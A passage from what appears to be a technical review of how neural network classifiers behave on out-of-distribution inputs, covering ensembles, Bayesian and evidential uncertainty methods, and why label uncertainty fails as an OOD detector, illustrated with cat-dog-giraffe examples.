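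"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" measures how much a test set differs from the training set by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. A score of 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. The paper also measures how far the network's outputs are from the best constant answer. For classifiers, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. If cats and dogs are equally common, the constant answer is 50% for each. An output of 88% dog has a divergence of 0.33 from that answer, and 55% dog has 0.005. Over five training runs per dataset, the outputs were generally closer to the constant answer on test sets that differed more from the training set.

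The proposed mechanism is that the features, the numbers one layer of the network passes to the next, shrink as inputs move away from the training data. A layer multiplies its features by weights and adds constants, so if the features shrink to zero, only the constants are left and the network returns the same answer for every picture. Kang and colleagues checked this on rotated digits and on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise. As the pictures became less like the training data, the weighted features in the later layers became smaller, because they pointed less in the few directions to which the weights respond strongly. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, the output came close to the best constant answer. They found similar trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with and without normalisation layers.

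When classes are balanced, the best constant prediction gives them equal probabilities, but small logits also give nearly equal probabilities. Experiments on such classifiers therefore can't distinguish drift towards the best constant from simple shrinkage of the outputs. To separate the two, Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number together with a standard deviation. The best constant prediction for that task has a large standard deviation, while shrinkage would make the standard deviation smaller. The predicted standard deviation grew as the inputs became less like the training data, as expected if the outputs drift towards the best constant.

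Their theory explains why the constants should be roughly right, though only for a simplified network with two classes. The final constant is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 for dog, −1 for cat) over the training examples closest to the boundary. It therefore reflects the class frequencies only if these examples contain about the same mix of cats and dogs as the whole training set.

This evidence is more relevant to inputs that fit one of the original labels, such as cartoon dogs and new breeds, than to inputs that fit none, such as giraffes, because every test set kept those labels. The product-review result may also be partly due to how Kang and colleagues chose the inputs. They kept only the out-of-distribution reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about misclassified inputs anyway.

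They also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a network, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. The outputs of a network that estimates age from faces moved towards the constant when they blurred the pictures, but not when they added speckle, which raised the predicted ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as wrinkles.

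### When to expect each pattern

Rocha and colleagues think both findings are correct in their own settings. They limit the claim about divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and observe that softmax probabilities can't diverge. However, the logits behind those probabilities can, and diverging logits push a probability to 1.

Both patterns can occur in the same network, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies as α grows without limit, while the theory of Kang and colleagues considers inputs of limited length. Suppose the training set has 900 dogs and 100 cats, so that the constants favour "dog" by 2.2. Suppose also that a foreign picture activates the features so weakly that this gap falls by only 0.01 for each unit of α. At α = 1, the unscaled picture gets 90% dog, which is the best constant answer. At α = 220 the output is 50% for each class, and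 at α = 1,000 it is 99.96% cat.

On real pictures, the drift toward the constant answer is often far from complete. The CIFAR-10 network in the table had an average confidence of 95% on familiar pictures and 76% on CIFAR-100. The constant answer would give 10%, so confidence fell only about a fifth of the way. The digit network's confidence fell more than half the way on noise.

More recent measurements weaken the case for shrinking features as a general explanation. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 ImageNet models and, in a range of them, compared the size of the final features for different kinds of picture. Noise tended to produce small features, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but natural photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes often produced larger features than ImageNet's own pictures. Large features don't guarantee a confident output, because they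 may point in a direction that favours no class.

Current models also remain highly confident on foreign pictures. Müller and Hein used the highest class probability to detect pictures from five foreign datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures, the models wrongly accepted an average of 53% of the foreign ones (the FPR@95), ranging from 27% for the best model to 72% for the worst. Some of these datasets contain a few pictures that do show ImageNet classes, but the best model still accepted 29% of a dataset whose makers had removed such pictures. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) likewise finds a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly foreign pictures.

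| Input | What happens inside the network | Likely output |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily blurred picture of a dog | Features fade | Near the class frequencies |
| Photograph of a giraffe | Features stay strong, and some resemble those of cats or dogs | Hard to predict, often confident |
| Pattern that imitates a learned feature | That feature grows | Confident |
| Unbounded number far beyond the training range, in a ReLU network without normalisation | Logits grow with distance | Nearly certain |

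These tendencies have exceptions. The CIFAR-10 network assigned higher confidence to smoothed noise than to photographs of unfamiliar objects, although the noise is surely less like its training images.

### What the output measures

The last layer of a cat-and-dog classifier computes

log[p(dog)/p(cat)] = (w_dog − w_cat) · φ(x) + (b_dog − b_cat)

Here φ(x) is the list of final features, w_dog and w_cat are the weights for each class, and b_dog and b_cat are the constants. The expression is zero on a flat boundary through the space of features. Its size is proportional to the distance from that boundary, and its sign shows which side the features are on. An output of 88% dog therefore means the features lie on the dog side, at the distance where the expression equals 2.

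That is true of any picture, including the giraffe, but it leaves out much. One of Müller and Hein's models has 1,024 final features. If such a network had only two classes, its output would depend on a single combination of those features, which could change in 1,023 other independent directions without affecting it. A spaniel and a giraffe can therefore be equally far from the boundary even when their features are very different.

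Real features rarely have simple names, but suppose one measures muzzle length and another measures how strongly the picture shows something like a slit pupil, both from 0 to 1. Let the log ratio be 4 × muzzle − 5 × pupil − 1. A wolf that scores 1 for muzzle and 0 for pupil gets 95% dog. The giraffe, with 0.75 and 0, gets 88% dog. A striped cushion scores 0 for muzzle and 0.6 for pupil, because of the dark slits between its stripes, and gets 98% cat.

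The wolf's score of 95% dog carries usable information. Wolves and dogs are close relatives, so along with a long muzzle they share similar teeth, a similar build and many other traits that the network never measured. The score would be useful to a farmer who wants an alarm for anything that hunts like a dog. Some evidence suggests that networks can place related animals sensibly. The networks of Peterson and colleagues gave zebras, ibexes and similar animals their assigned labels about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But the wolf's score isn't the probability that the animal is a domestic dog, because the network never had to separate wolves from dogs and could give either one the same score.

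In the training photographs of cats and dogs, only cats had slit pupils, so a slit was a reliable sign of a cat. It isn't a reliable sign on upholstery, so the cushion's score of 98% cat indicates at most that something in the picture resembles a slit. The speckled faces are a similar case, if Kang and colleagues are right about the wrinkles. The network responded to a real property of the picture, its uneven texture, but that texture was no longer related to age.

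Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, give a striking example. They fed a picture of random pixel noise to five well-known ImageNet networks. The top labels were chainlink fence (31%), poncho (32%), chain mail (29%), window screen (5%) and cardigan (12%). All of these things have a fine, repeated texture, so the labels aren't arbitrary, even though the picture shows none of them. The probabilities are also far above the 0.1% of a uniform output. (Texture pictures cause trouble for detectors that rely on confidence as well.)

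The giraffe falls between the wolf and the cushion. It does have a long muzzle, but anyone who infers from "dog" that it eats meat or barks will be wrong. The score is useful only if the feature behind it still correlates with the property the user wants to know about, and the output doesn't show whether it does. One way to check is to collect pictures of wolves, foxes, giraffes and cushions and count how often a high "dog" score predicts that property.

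## How ensembles, Bayesian networks and Dirichlet models respond

An ensemble lets engineers check whether networks that are equally good on cats and dogs also agree about the giraffe, which one network's output of 88% dog can't show. They train several networks on the same pictures from different random starting weights, average their outputs, and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

Bayesian methods give this idea an exact form. A prior, p(w), assigns a probability to every possible setting w of the weights before training. Bayes' theorem combines it with the training data D to give the posterior, p(w|D), which favours the settings that fit the data. The posterior predictive distribution averages the outputs of all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

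p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. An ensemble approximates it roughly by averaging the predictions of a few good weight settings.

The entropy H of the averaged output splits into two parts:

H[average output] = average of H[each output] + mutual information

The usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual networks' outputs. Epistemic uncertainty is usually measured by the mutual information, which is how much the entropy of the networks' averaged output would fall, on average, if we learned which network was right.

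| Four outputs for "dog" | Average | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

A blurred photograph of a cat or dog should produce four outputs of 0.5. For the giraffe, researchers hope for confident outputs that conflict. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so only the disagreement between outputs distinguishes them. Valdenegro-Toro describes the common teaching that model uncertainty should be low where training points are dense and increase where they are sparse. In his example, a model is trained on one cycle of a sine wave, and its error bars widen on both sides of the training range.

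Training an ensemble doesn't guarantee that its networks will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The loss rewards each network for fitting the cat and dog pictures, but it doesn't reward the networks for differing on other inputs. Networks with the same architecture and training pictures may well learn the same features. If all four rely on muzzle length, they can all return 99% dog for the giraffe, and the measured epistemic uncertainty is then zero.

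### The prior determines the uncertainty off the data

An exact posterior need not do better than four networks, as D'Angelo and Henning show with a thought experiment. Suppose only two models are possible, they give different outputs for every input, and one of them generated the data. Once there are enough data to identify that model, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even in regions without data.

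For example, suppose Model 1 gives "dog" a probability of 90% for a typical dog photograph and 99% for the giraffe, while Model 2 gives 10% and 1%. If the models are equally likely at first, the epistemic uncertainty about the giraffe is 0.92 bits. One dog photograph labelled "dog" makes Model 1 nine times as likely as Model 2, and the uncertainty falls to 0.41 bits. After three such photographs it is 0.01 bits, and the posterior predictive distribution gives "dog" a probability of 99% for the giraffe, although the data included no giraffes.

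*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the same point about unlimited data. With unlimited data, the posterior settles on one setting of the weights, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input. But a giraffe is as foreign to a classifier trained on a billion pictures of pets as to one trained on a thousand, so epistemic uncertainty can't be the right test for foreign inputs. This argument assumes that the training data can single out one model. More pictures of pets won't remove the uncertainty if models agree on every cat and dog but differ on giraffes, which may happen.

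Some Bayesian models do behave as the common teaching describes. A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on the functions that turn inputs into outputs. Its kernel, k(x, x'), is the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x') = exp(−distance² / 2l²)

the covariance depends only on the distance between the inputs, compared with a length scale l. A single noise-free training point then leaves a share of 1 − exp(−r²) of the prior variance at a distance of r length scales. That share is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at r = 1 and 0.98 at r = 2. The model starts out uncertain everywhere, and each observation reduces the uncertainty only in its own neighbourhood. D'Angelo and Henning describe the result as roughly a constant minus p(x), although they expect this approximation to get much worse for inputs with many dimensions, such as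 pictures.

Infinitely wide Bayesian networks are also Gaussian processes if their weights have a suitable prior, and the activation function determines the kernel. The ReLU kernel doesn't work like the RBF kernel. In its simplest form, with one hidden layer and no added constants, the correlation between the outputs at two inputs depends only on the angle θ between them:

correlation = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

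The correlation between the outputs for two pictures is 1 when the angle between the pictures is 0 degrees, 0.61 at 60 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. Pixel values are never negative, so two pictures can't be more than 90 degrees apart, and the correlation never falls below 0.32 however different they are. Tripling every pixel value gives a brighter picture at 0 degrees from the original, so the output for the original completely determines the output for the brighter one.

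To rule out errors from approximate inference, D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact posterior for an infinitely wide ReLU network with two layers, using points from two clusters in a plane. The network's uncertainty followed the data less well than the RBF process's did. They found similar patterns in finite networks when they sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow method. In another exact calculation, on pairs of handwritten digits, one picture of clothing had much lower uncertainty than one ordinary test digit. They chose these two images because they were extremes, so the comparison doesn't show how often this happens.

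Cosine activations give a kernel close to the RBF one, so an engineer could choose an architecture whose uncertainty rises away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning argue that this may reduce accuracy. They fitted two Gaussian processes to points from a repeating curve. The one with an RBF kernel became uncertain outside the data and had a mean squared error of 0.029 on held-out points. The one with a periodic kernel had an error of only 0.014, but it stayed confident far from the data. This example has one-dimensional inputs and shows only that accuracy and caution can conflict. Similarly, a prior that favours classifying animals by their outlines might make plausible networks agree on a cartoon dog, where agreement is useful, but also on a giraffe, where it is not.

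### A Gaussian over the last layer

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) describes a Bayesian method that needs much less computation. It keeps the features φ(x) of an ordinary trained network fixed and replaces the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. The covariance Σ comes from the Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move. The variance is large in directions where the weights can move far without spoiling the fit.

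With two classes, the gap between the logits is then also Gaussian, with mean μ · φ(x), where μ is the trained weight vector, and variance φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x). Averaging the output over this distribution gives approximately

p(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = μ · φ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x))

Along a ray that leads far from the data, the mean gap eventually grows in proportion to distance, which is why an ordinary ReLU network approaches certainty. But the standard deviation of the gap also grows in proportion to distance, so the ratio z approaches a constant and the probability levels off below 100%. In the earlier example of a ray, the gap grows by 0.2 per unit of distance.

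| Distance | Ordinary network | Standard deviation grows by 0.05 per unit | Standard deviation grows by 0.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | 87% | 65% |
| 50 | 99.995% | 99.5% | 65% |
| Limit | 100% | 99.8% | 65% |

A limit below 100% can still be very high. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is at most the probability for z = ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ), where λ is the smallest variance under Σ in any direction. More training data usually reduce that variance, which raises this upper bound towards 100%.

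The size of Σ also depends on the variance of the prior over the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues choose this variance to give high confidence on held-out ordinary images and low confidence on random noise. The low confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore comes partly from tuning for it, as in outlier exposure, though here only one number is tuned.

They tested the method on several pairs of classes that are hard for networks to tell apart, using noise with every pixel value multiplied by 100. For one CIFAR-10 pair, the average confidence on this noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%. The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer correction reduced the ten-class CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but reduced the digit network's confidence only from 100.0% to 99.9%.

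The correction did less on real pictures from outside the training distribution. It lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it also lowered confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 97.1% to 92.8%. The AUROC for telling the two sets apart rose only from 0.958 to 0.964.

With two classes, the correction never moves an output across 50%. This preserves the network's accuracy, but a giraffe that the original network labels "dog" keeps that label. The correction also leaves the features unchanged, so if the giraffe's features happen to match those of a spaniel, both pictures get the same z and the same variance, and the variance can't be used to detect that the giraffe is unfamiliar.

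### Uncertainty that more cats and dogs cannot remove

Textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses a world with two kinds of input, 0 and 1. Every training example is of kind 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. A hidden bit J, also a fair coin flip, determines the label of every input of kind 1. To apply this to the giraffe, let kind 0 be pictures of pets, let kind 1 be pictures of giraffes, and let J be an office rule that tells annotators which button to press for a giraffe. (The pets' labels needn't be coin flips, as long as they don't depend on the rule.)

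Someone who knows the rule knows the giraffe's label, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The training data D carry no information about J. If Y is the giraffe's label, then

I(J; Y | D) = H(J) = log 2

which is one bit, whether there are ten pets in the training set or ten billion. A single labelled giraffe reveals J, and the uncertainty falls to zero. The mutual information classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic. The definition says that none of it is, because more pets don't reduce it.

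Young therefore replaces the usual division in two with a division in three.

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if J is known | Annotators sometimes press the wrong button |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The network has seen too few cats |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The rule for giraffes is unknown |

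If annotators break the giraffe rule 10% of the time, the label still has one bit of uncertainty, of which 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are mechanism-reducible. More pet examples change neither amount. Ten labelled giraffes reduce the 0.53 bits to less than 0.01, by Young's bound.

The contradiction is exact only if the training process never produces a giraffe, but a tiny share of giraffes makes little practical difference. If annotators always follow the rule, one giraffe is enough to reveal it. With one giraffe per million pictures, an average of 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the rule remains after a million pictures, because some training sets of that size contain no giraffe. After ten million pictures, the average is 0.00005 bits.

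More data of the familiar kind can even increase epistemic uncertainty. For any new observation Z, Young shows that the expected reduction is

I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

Learning Z reduces epistemic uncertainty by the information Z gives about J, minus the information it would give about J to someone who already knew the label. This difference can be negative. Suppose J and the label are independent coin flips, so knowing J doesn't help predict the label and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If Z is only whether the two match, then once Z is known, J determines the label and the epistemic uncertainty rises to one bit.

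Young also found a smaller increase in epistemic uncertainty when the data could have come from either of two Gaussian processes. The two processes behave identically between −3 and 3, where all the training points lay, and differently outside that range. At 4, the epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.0115 nats with two training points to 0.0145 with 32 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The extra points made each process's prediction at 4 more precise without showing which process was right.

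One can defend the textbook definition by saying that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young replies that reducibility then depends on which data one may collect, which the division in three makes explicit. In practice, many systems also follow the stricter reading and respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, which in this example means more pictures of pets. Calibration tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a network that returns 50% "dog" for giraffes is perfectly calibrated if half of all offices tell their annotators to press "dog".

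The example needs a J, though, because if annotators can reject the giraffe or have no rule for it, there is no hidden fact about whether its label is "cat" or "dog". Even where a rule exists, seeing the giraffe's label removes uncertainty about the rule, not about what the animal is.

### What the disagreement in an ensemble measures

Young then asks whether an ensemble's disagreement would at least equal the true mutual information. It need not, for a reason that depends on the networks' training.

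Suppose training covers many offices, each with its own rule, and includes giraffes whose labels the networks must predict without knowing the rule. Predicting 50% then minimizes the log loss, so every well-trained network converges on that answer, and their disagreement disappears while the uncertainty about the rule remains. In Young's experiment, with labels that broke the rule 10% of the time, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The true value was 0.368 throughout, because a faithful sample from the posterior would have contained some networks that returned 10% and others that returned 90%.

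An ensemble trained once on pets, with no giraffes, is closer to Young's other case, a linear model with more weights than training examples. Suppose a classifier has one weight for muzzle length and another for neck length, and every cat and dog scores zero for neck length. The neck weight never affects the training loss, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. A giraffe scores 1 for neck length, so each network in the ensemble adds its own random starting weight to the logit.

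If the muzzle alone gives a logit of 2, or 88% dog, and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, most of the networks return between 87% and 89%. With a standard deviation of 3, most return between 27% and 99%. The networks learned the same thing from the data in both cases. The difference comes from the starting scale, which an engineer chose, usually to make training run smoothly.

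Young derives the formula for linear models that predict a number. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where α is the scale of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that points in directions absent from the training inputs. A Bayesian model whose prior has scale τ gives τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. It is 1% of the correct value when α is a tenth of τ, and 100 times the correct value when α is ten times τ. In tests with 60 weights, 20 training examples and 256 models, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

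The factor Px depends on what is new about the giraffe, so this disagreement is more than noise and could help rank inputs even when its size is arbitrary. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between these two cases, because engineers stop training early and tune the starting scale, so neither result can be used to predict how much a particular ensemble will disagree about a giraffe.

### Networks that report their own uncertainty

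Training and running many networks takes a lot of compute. Some researchers instead train one network to return a distribution over possible class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. With two classes, "cat" and "dog", the Dirichlet has two positive parameters, α_cat and α_dog, and the average probability of "dog" is α_dog / (α_cat + α_dog). A larger sum of the two parameters means a narrower distribution.

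| Parameters (cat, dog) | Average p(dog) | Standard deviation | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50% | 5 points | A blurred cat or dog |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 29 points | A giraffe |
| 1, 99 | 99% | 1 point | A clear dog |

With parameters of 1 and 1, the distribution is flat, so every value of p(dog) from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Prior networks are trained on foreign pictures with this flat distribution as the target, much as in outlier exposure. Evidential networks, which need no foreign pictures, compute a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class and add 1 to get the parameters, so an input with no evidence gets the flat distribution.

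This can preserve information that softmax discards. The spaniel at the start had logits of 1.2 and 3.2, and the giraffe had −3 and −1, yet softmax gave both an 88% probability of being a dog. If an evidential network uses the exponentials of these logits as evidence, the spaniel gets parameters of 4.32 and 25.53, and the giraffe gets 1.05 and 1.37. The expected probability of dog is then 86% for the spaniel, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and 57% for the giraffe, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The improvement depends entirely on the giraffe having low logits, which the training data don't ensure.

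A common test of evidential Dirichlet networks trains them on handwritten digits and uses letters as the foreign inputs. A network can score well just by giving letters less total evidence than digits, even if the amount of uncertainty it reports for either is wrong. Ordinary networks already do fairly well on this test. In experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, the highest class probability of a plain digit network separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.892. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that evidential methods are better understood as detectors of foreign inputs than as measures of uncertainty. They argue that any practical success of these methods comes despite poor uncertainty estimates.

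Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examine losses that draw class probabilities from the network's distribution, score each one against the label, and average the scores. Such a loss can reward a network for understating its uncertainty, whichever label occurs. Suppose the distribution gives equal chances to p(dog) = 0.9 and p(dog) = 0.5. If the label is "dog", the average log loss is (0.105 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.399, while a distribution concentrated on the average, 0.7, has a loss of 0.357. If the label is "cat", the concentrated distribution also has the lower loss, at 1.204 against 1.498.

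For repeated tosses of one coin, a loss of this kind is lowest when the distribution over the probability of heads has no spread and sits on the observed frequency. The loss therefore favors complete certainty that the probability is 0.7, whether the data are seven heads in ten tosses or seven million in ten million. Bengs and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data from which a network could learn the right spread. The coin has a single probability of heads, and the spread describes what the learner doesn't know about it, so the spread has no true value in the world to observe.

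No loss that compares a report with a single label can reward every forecaster for honestly reporting their uncertainty about a class probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that p(dog) is 50%, and another thinks it is either 99% or 1%, with equal chances. Both expect the label "dog" half the time, so they expect the same average loss for any distribution they might report. The same report is therefore best for both, although their honest reports differ. Two independent labels for the same picture would help, because the first forecaster expects them to agree 50% of the time and the second 98%, but pictures outside the training set have no labels.

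Designers usually prevent false certainty by adding a penalty, which *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) explains is for departures from the flat distribution. The remaining uncertainty then depends on the penalty's weight. Suppose the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat distribution, with a weight of 0.1, and the loss is averaged over coin tosses. Seven heads in ten tosses then give parameters of 8 for heads and 4 for tails. Seven million heads in ten million tosses give the same parameters, so the standard deviation is 13 percentage points in both cases.

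Those parameters happen to be exactly right for ten tosses under a flat prior. For ten million tosses, the correct standard deviation is about 0.01 points. This is a simple example of a fault Shen and colleagues discuss, which is that the epistemic uncertainty of evidential networks doesn't vanish even with infinite data. A penalty can make a network output a wide distribution, with a width chosen by the designer.

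### Tests with known class frequencies

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested whether models become more uncertain away from the training data. They generated two classes of points in a plane, with the true class frequencies known everywhere, and trained six kinds of model on up to 10,000 points. Nearly all the training points lay within a few dozen units of the centre, while the out-of-distribution test points were either 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away.

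All six kinds of model were fairly well calibrated where there were plenty of data. Far from the training data, the ReLU networks mostly gave one class a probability of nearly 100%, and their estimated uncertainty was almost zero. This held for ensembles, for an ensemble variant with a modified loss, and for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the outputs of one network while randomly switching off some of its units. Evidential networks also had almost no estimated uncertainty there in most cases. On ordinary test points, their estimated uncertainty increased with more training data, when it should have decreased. Far from the training data, a Gaussian process gave probabilities close to 50% with high uncertainty.

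Near-certainty can be correct here because, although both classes have some probability at every distance, one is vastly more common than the other far from the centre. On one dataset, the networks matched the true frequencies almost perfectly at the edge of the data, but their outputs didn't indicate that there were few or no training examples there.

Changing the training settings rarely helped. Some settings made ReLU networks more uncertain on distant points but also made them perform worse on ordinary ones, often much worse. Replacing ReLU with tanh, an activation function whose output is bounded, sometimes raised uncertainty on distant points without reducing accuracy.

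Grefsrud and colleagues then made the two classes statistically identical, so that the correct probability was 50% everywhere. Far from the data, the ensembles' probabilities varied widely with the training settings and with the direction from the centre. With suitable settings, evidential networks returned 50% but with almost no uncertainty, which is the output intended for an ambiguous input rather than an unfamiliar one. The Gaussian process failed this time because the fitted variance of its outputs shrank towards zero as the training set grew, and so did its uncertainty everywhere.

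Only a Dirichlet process mixture model, which also estimates how common the inputs are, gave distant points a probability near 50% with high uncertainty. But on the other datasets, its probabilities for distant points drifted towards 100% as the training set grew, possibly because of numerical errors.

These are three artificial datasets with two-dimensional inputs, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from them. But they suggest that a model trained only to predict labels may never give uncertainties that depend on how common an input is, and that the obvious alternative is to use methods that estimate directly how common it is.

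## Whether high uncertainty identifies inputs from outside

A cat-and-dog classifier's uncertainty about which label fits a picture does not reliably indicate whether the picture came from outside the training distribution. A blurred photograph of a cat may leave the label unclear even though such photographs are common in the training distribution. If the classifier assigns a 99% probability of "dog" to a picture of a giraffe, its output shows almost no uncertainty even though the picture comes from outside that distribution.

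Many detectors use uncertainty about the label to decide whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that small fixes can't make this reliable, because a classifier trained only on its own classes isn't trained to learn what sets them apart from everything else. For example, a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane because the image contains a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, gives the full experiments.

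### Features the classifier had no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. They then tried to detect pictures of dogs using the Mahalanobis distance, which measured how far the network's final features for a picture lay from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because fur, which dogs also have, is enough to tell a cat from a truck.

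For networks trained on ImageNet, they estimated how much of the problem comes from the features themselves. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of pictures from both inside and outside ImageNet. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, the hand-selected set of unseen classes. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

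The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it also counts directions that are irrelevant to the out-of-distribution images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals, so choosing which directions to keep requires knowing what kind of images will turn up.

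*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the oracle as a standard. Lee and Kang fitted linear detectors to half of a foreign dataset and tested them on the other half, which is roughly how the oracle works. They then fitted the detectors to other foreign datasets, leaving the test dataset out entirely.

| Detector | AUROC, ImageNet networks | AUROC, CIFAR-100 networks |
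|---|---|---|
| Fitted to half of the test dataset | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Fitted to other foreign datasets | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| Simple distance-based score, no foreign pictures | 0.891 | 0.808 |

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, a detector fitted to outside images from the wrong dataset did worse than one fitted without any. This supports the claim that the useful features depend on which outside inputs the detector faces, but it also means the oracle's lead over ordinary detectors overstates the gain possible on unknown inputs.

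A faulty benchmark can also make detectors look worse than they are. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a detector for foreign documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The "foreign" documents were memos, which the network had trained on. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. Even in 19 clean settings, however, no detector without labelled foreign examples matched a classifier trained with them, which reached 0.87 to 1.00.

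### Ambiguous pictures from inside, confident answers outside

An uncertain output is often correct for a familiar picture, which is a further problem for detectors that use the logits or class probabilities. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so no single label should get all the probability. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. They also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and tested it on pictures of dogs. Its confidence on the dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks.

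They then tested 14 ImageNet models on three foreign datasets. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% when the score was the highest class probability, and above 60% for the entropy, the largest logit and the energy score. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures sent to a pet classifier are giraffes, and a detector with an FPR@95 of 66.5% screens them. It rejects 5% of the 9,900 pets, which is 495, and 33.5% of the giraffes, which is about 34. Giraffes make up 6% of the rejected pictures, compared with 1% of all pictures, so a high uncertainty score raises the odds that a picture is foreign but is still poor evidence that it is.

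The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so it depends on their overall level, which softmax discards. The spaniel with logits of 1.2 and 3.2 scores 3.3, and the giraffe with −3 and −1 scores −0.9, although softmax gives both 88% dog. The gain on real pictures is smaller. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists results for a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, on three datasets very unlike ImageNet. The energy score had an average AUROC of 0.895 and an FPR@95 of 38%, compared with 0.852 and 51% for the highest class probability.

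These figures are better than those of Li and colleagues, who report an FPR@95 of 70% rather than 43% for the same architecture, score and foreign dataset (iNaturalist). Different training recipes or test images presumably explain the gap. The argument shouldn't rely heavily on a figure that varies this much by itself.

Current models still accept many outside inputs on harder tests. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched ImageNet's own validation set and found 655 pictures that belong to none of its classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". The best of their supervised classifiers, with the best of 21 detectors, accepted 64.4% of these pictures at the usual threshold. Since the pictures came through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, a detector can't rely on a difference in source. They are also unusually hard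 cases, because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already mistaken each one for a member of a class. A giraffe among pets should be easier to detect.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in language. In one example, they tested a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs based on image captions. It classed about 95% of them as familiar. However, those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so a confident answer may well have been correct, which makes this example weaker evidence of failure.

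### Outlier exposure, an extra class and larger models

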